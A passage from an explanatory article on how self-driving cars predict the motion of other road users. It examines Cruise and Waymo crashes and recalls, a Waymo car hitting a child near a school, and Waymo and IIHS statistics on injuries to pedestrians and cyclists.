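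The software already treated the bus as a unit, but this didn't prevent the crash. Using the link between the two sections in both directions might have prevented it, though this is an inference, not a finding by Cruise or NHTSA. When the rear section of a bus brakes, the front must be slowing down too, so the software could have used the rear section, which it could see, to correct its forecast for the front, which it couldn't. With a predictor that ignored the front and followed the measured speed of the rear, the car would probably also have braked sooner.

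Cruise's software kept predicting the motion of a road user's hidden part and gave that prediction more weight than the observed motion of the visible part. James and Bakolas's method instead deletes any road user it can no longer detect.

### The pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. The pickup extended across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane, and a second Waymo car then hit it too, Tech Brew (2024) reports. Nobody was injured. Waymo found that its cars had "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". It began updating its software nine days after the crashes, and the recall covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024).

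One possible explanation is that the predictor forecast that the pickup would travel in line with its wheels, as vehicles normally do. If a tow truck pulled a pickup along a lane at 10 m/s, with the pickup at an angle of 20° to the lane, a forecast along the pickup's own axis would move it 3.4 m sideways in one second, almost a full lane width. The car would then predict that the lane would be clear when the pickup was still in it.

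If that is what happened, treating the two trucks as one unit would probably have helped, because the pickup had to follow the tow truck, though this too is inference. On a straight road, a constant-velocity forecast would have done about as well, since the pickup's measured velocity already pointed along the lane. Treating the trucks as one unit would help more on a bend or when the tow truck braked.

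Software would also first have to detect that the vehicles are linked. A grouping method would separate a tow truck from a backward-facing pickup it is towing if it compared the directions the vehicles face, but not if it compared the directions they move.

Neither recall is good evidence for grouping pedestrians, because two friends at a kerb can still make different decisions. A tow bar or a joint forces both parts to move together, so the probability $c$ that they act as one is effectively 1.

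### The oncoming car that didn't turn

Cruise reported another kind of prediction error in 2022. One of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, travelling at about 18 m/s (40 mph) where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked. The other car instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car near the back.

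The car's lane suggested a right turn, but its speed was evidence against one. If sideways acceleration can't exceed 4 m/s², a car at 18 m/s needs a turning radius of about 80 m, far more than a street corner allows, so the driver would have had to brake hard first. A planner that also considered the car going straight might have avoided stopping in its path. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

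### Children near schools in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, having left a 15 mph zone about 12 m earlier. It braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

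Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. At a constant rate of braking, the distance needed is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only 15² = 225 for stopping completely from 15 mph. By this rough calculation, the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph and had started braking at the same point.

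NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash. In its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas NTSB's later account places it in the queue.

The NTSB's preliminary findings don't include a probable cause or what the car had predicted. A predictor can't forecast the path of a child the sensors haven't detected, and modelling the visible children as a group wouldn't have detected the girl. But a planner could slow the car when parents are dropping off children, without knowing where any particular child is.

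A second investigation concerns Waymo cars that passed school buses stopped with red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo finished updating its cars' software on 17 November 2025 and issued a recall over the problem that December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA hasn't yet reached a conclusion, and the problem may lie more in recognising or obeying the bus's signals than in predicting where children will go.

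### Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists

Crash counts and mileage are needed to work out how often driverless cars hurt people, because individual crashes don't show the rate. Waymo publishes both, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The figures below cover crashes in which anyone reported an injury, however minor and whoever was at fault.

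| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo marks both reductions as statistically significant. The intervals in the last column use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for small counts. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

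Waymo estimates those human figures from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. If this adjustment divides the count by 0.68, the unadjusted figures would be about 63 pedestrian crashes and 44 cyclist crashes. Waymo's reductions would then be 89% and 80%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment.

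Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), question this kind of adjustment in *Rise of the machines* because it assumes that the crashes human drivers don't report resemble the minor crashes that self-driving companies report. They instead read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 15% of crashes involving pedestrians, probably because companies have to report even very slight contact with a pedestrian.

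Their results still show fewer crashes for Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, its cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports. That is 68% lower, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own overall figure of 82%. But the difference varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the rate of reportable crashes 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

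Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. These empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between self-driving and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that caused an injury. They should have much less effect on injury figures for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

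Jang also found that the companies' descriptions sometimes leave out injuries. As a result, an AI model applying a rule like the IIHS one classed 7.5% of injury crashes as not worth reporting.

The human drivers in all these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars drive only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison.

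### Why crash rates can't isolate prediction

A crash rate measures the whole driving system. Waymo's cars have no human driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, Waymo designs them to follow the speed limit, and staff can advise them remotely. Each of these could reduce injuries even if the motion predictor were no better than assuming that everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity.

In collisions between vehicles crossing each other's path in straight lines, Jang found that driverless cars were stationary at the moment of impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. This difference doesn't show whether the driverless cars predicted the conflict and stopped early or just reacted quickly when the other vehicle appeared.

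Some crashes have almost nothing to do with the car's forecasts. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report on a collision in Miami Beach in July 2026. Another driver made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo car that had already stopped. The federal data list this as a Waymo crash in which a cyclist was seriously injured.

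If a bad forecast makes a car brake needlessly for a pedestrian and the driver behind runs into it, Teoh and colleagues would classify this as a rear-end crash, not a pedestrian crash. They found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven vehicles, so needless braking doesn't seem to be causing many collisions. But that figure doesn't show how often the cars brake needlessly.

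Comparing injury rates on real roads with and without group modelling would take a very long time. Waymo's cars have had 7 pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles. At that rate, each version of the software would have to drive about 1.9 billion miles, seven times the distance Waymo's cars have driven so far, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. A smaller benefit, or one limited to crashes involving groups, would take even longer to detect.

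### What developers have published about groups

Accounts of companies' prediction software only partly explain how it handles groups. According to the NTSB, Uber's 2018 software forecast the motion of one object at a time, giving each a class, a goal and several possible paths. Cruise's account of the bus crash describes linked forecasts, but for two parts of the same vehicle.

Waymo has described an onboard system that predicts what other road users will do, and its researchers designed StopNet to represent a crowd as occupied space. However, Waymo may not use that research model in its cars. We can't tell from these accounts whether a robotaxi approaching a family at a kerb predicts their movement as one unit, as linked individuals or as separate pedestrians.
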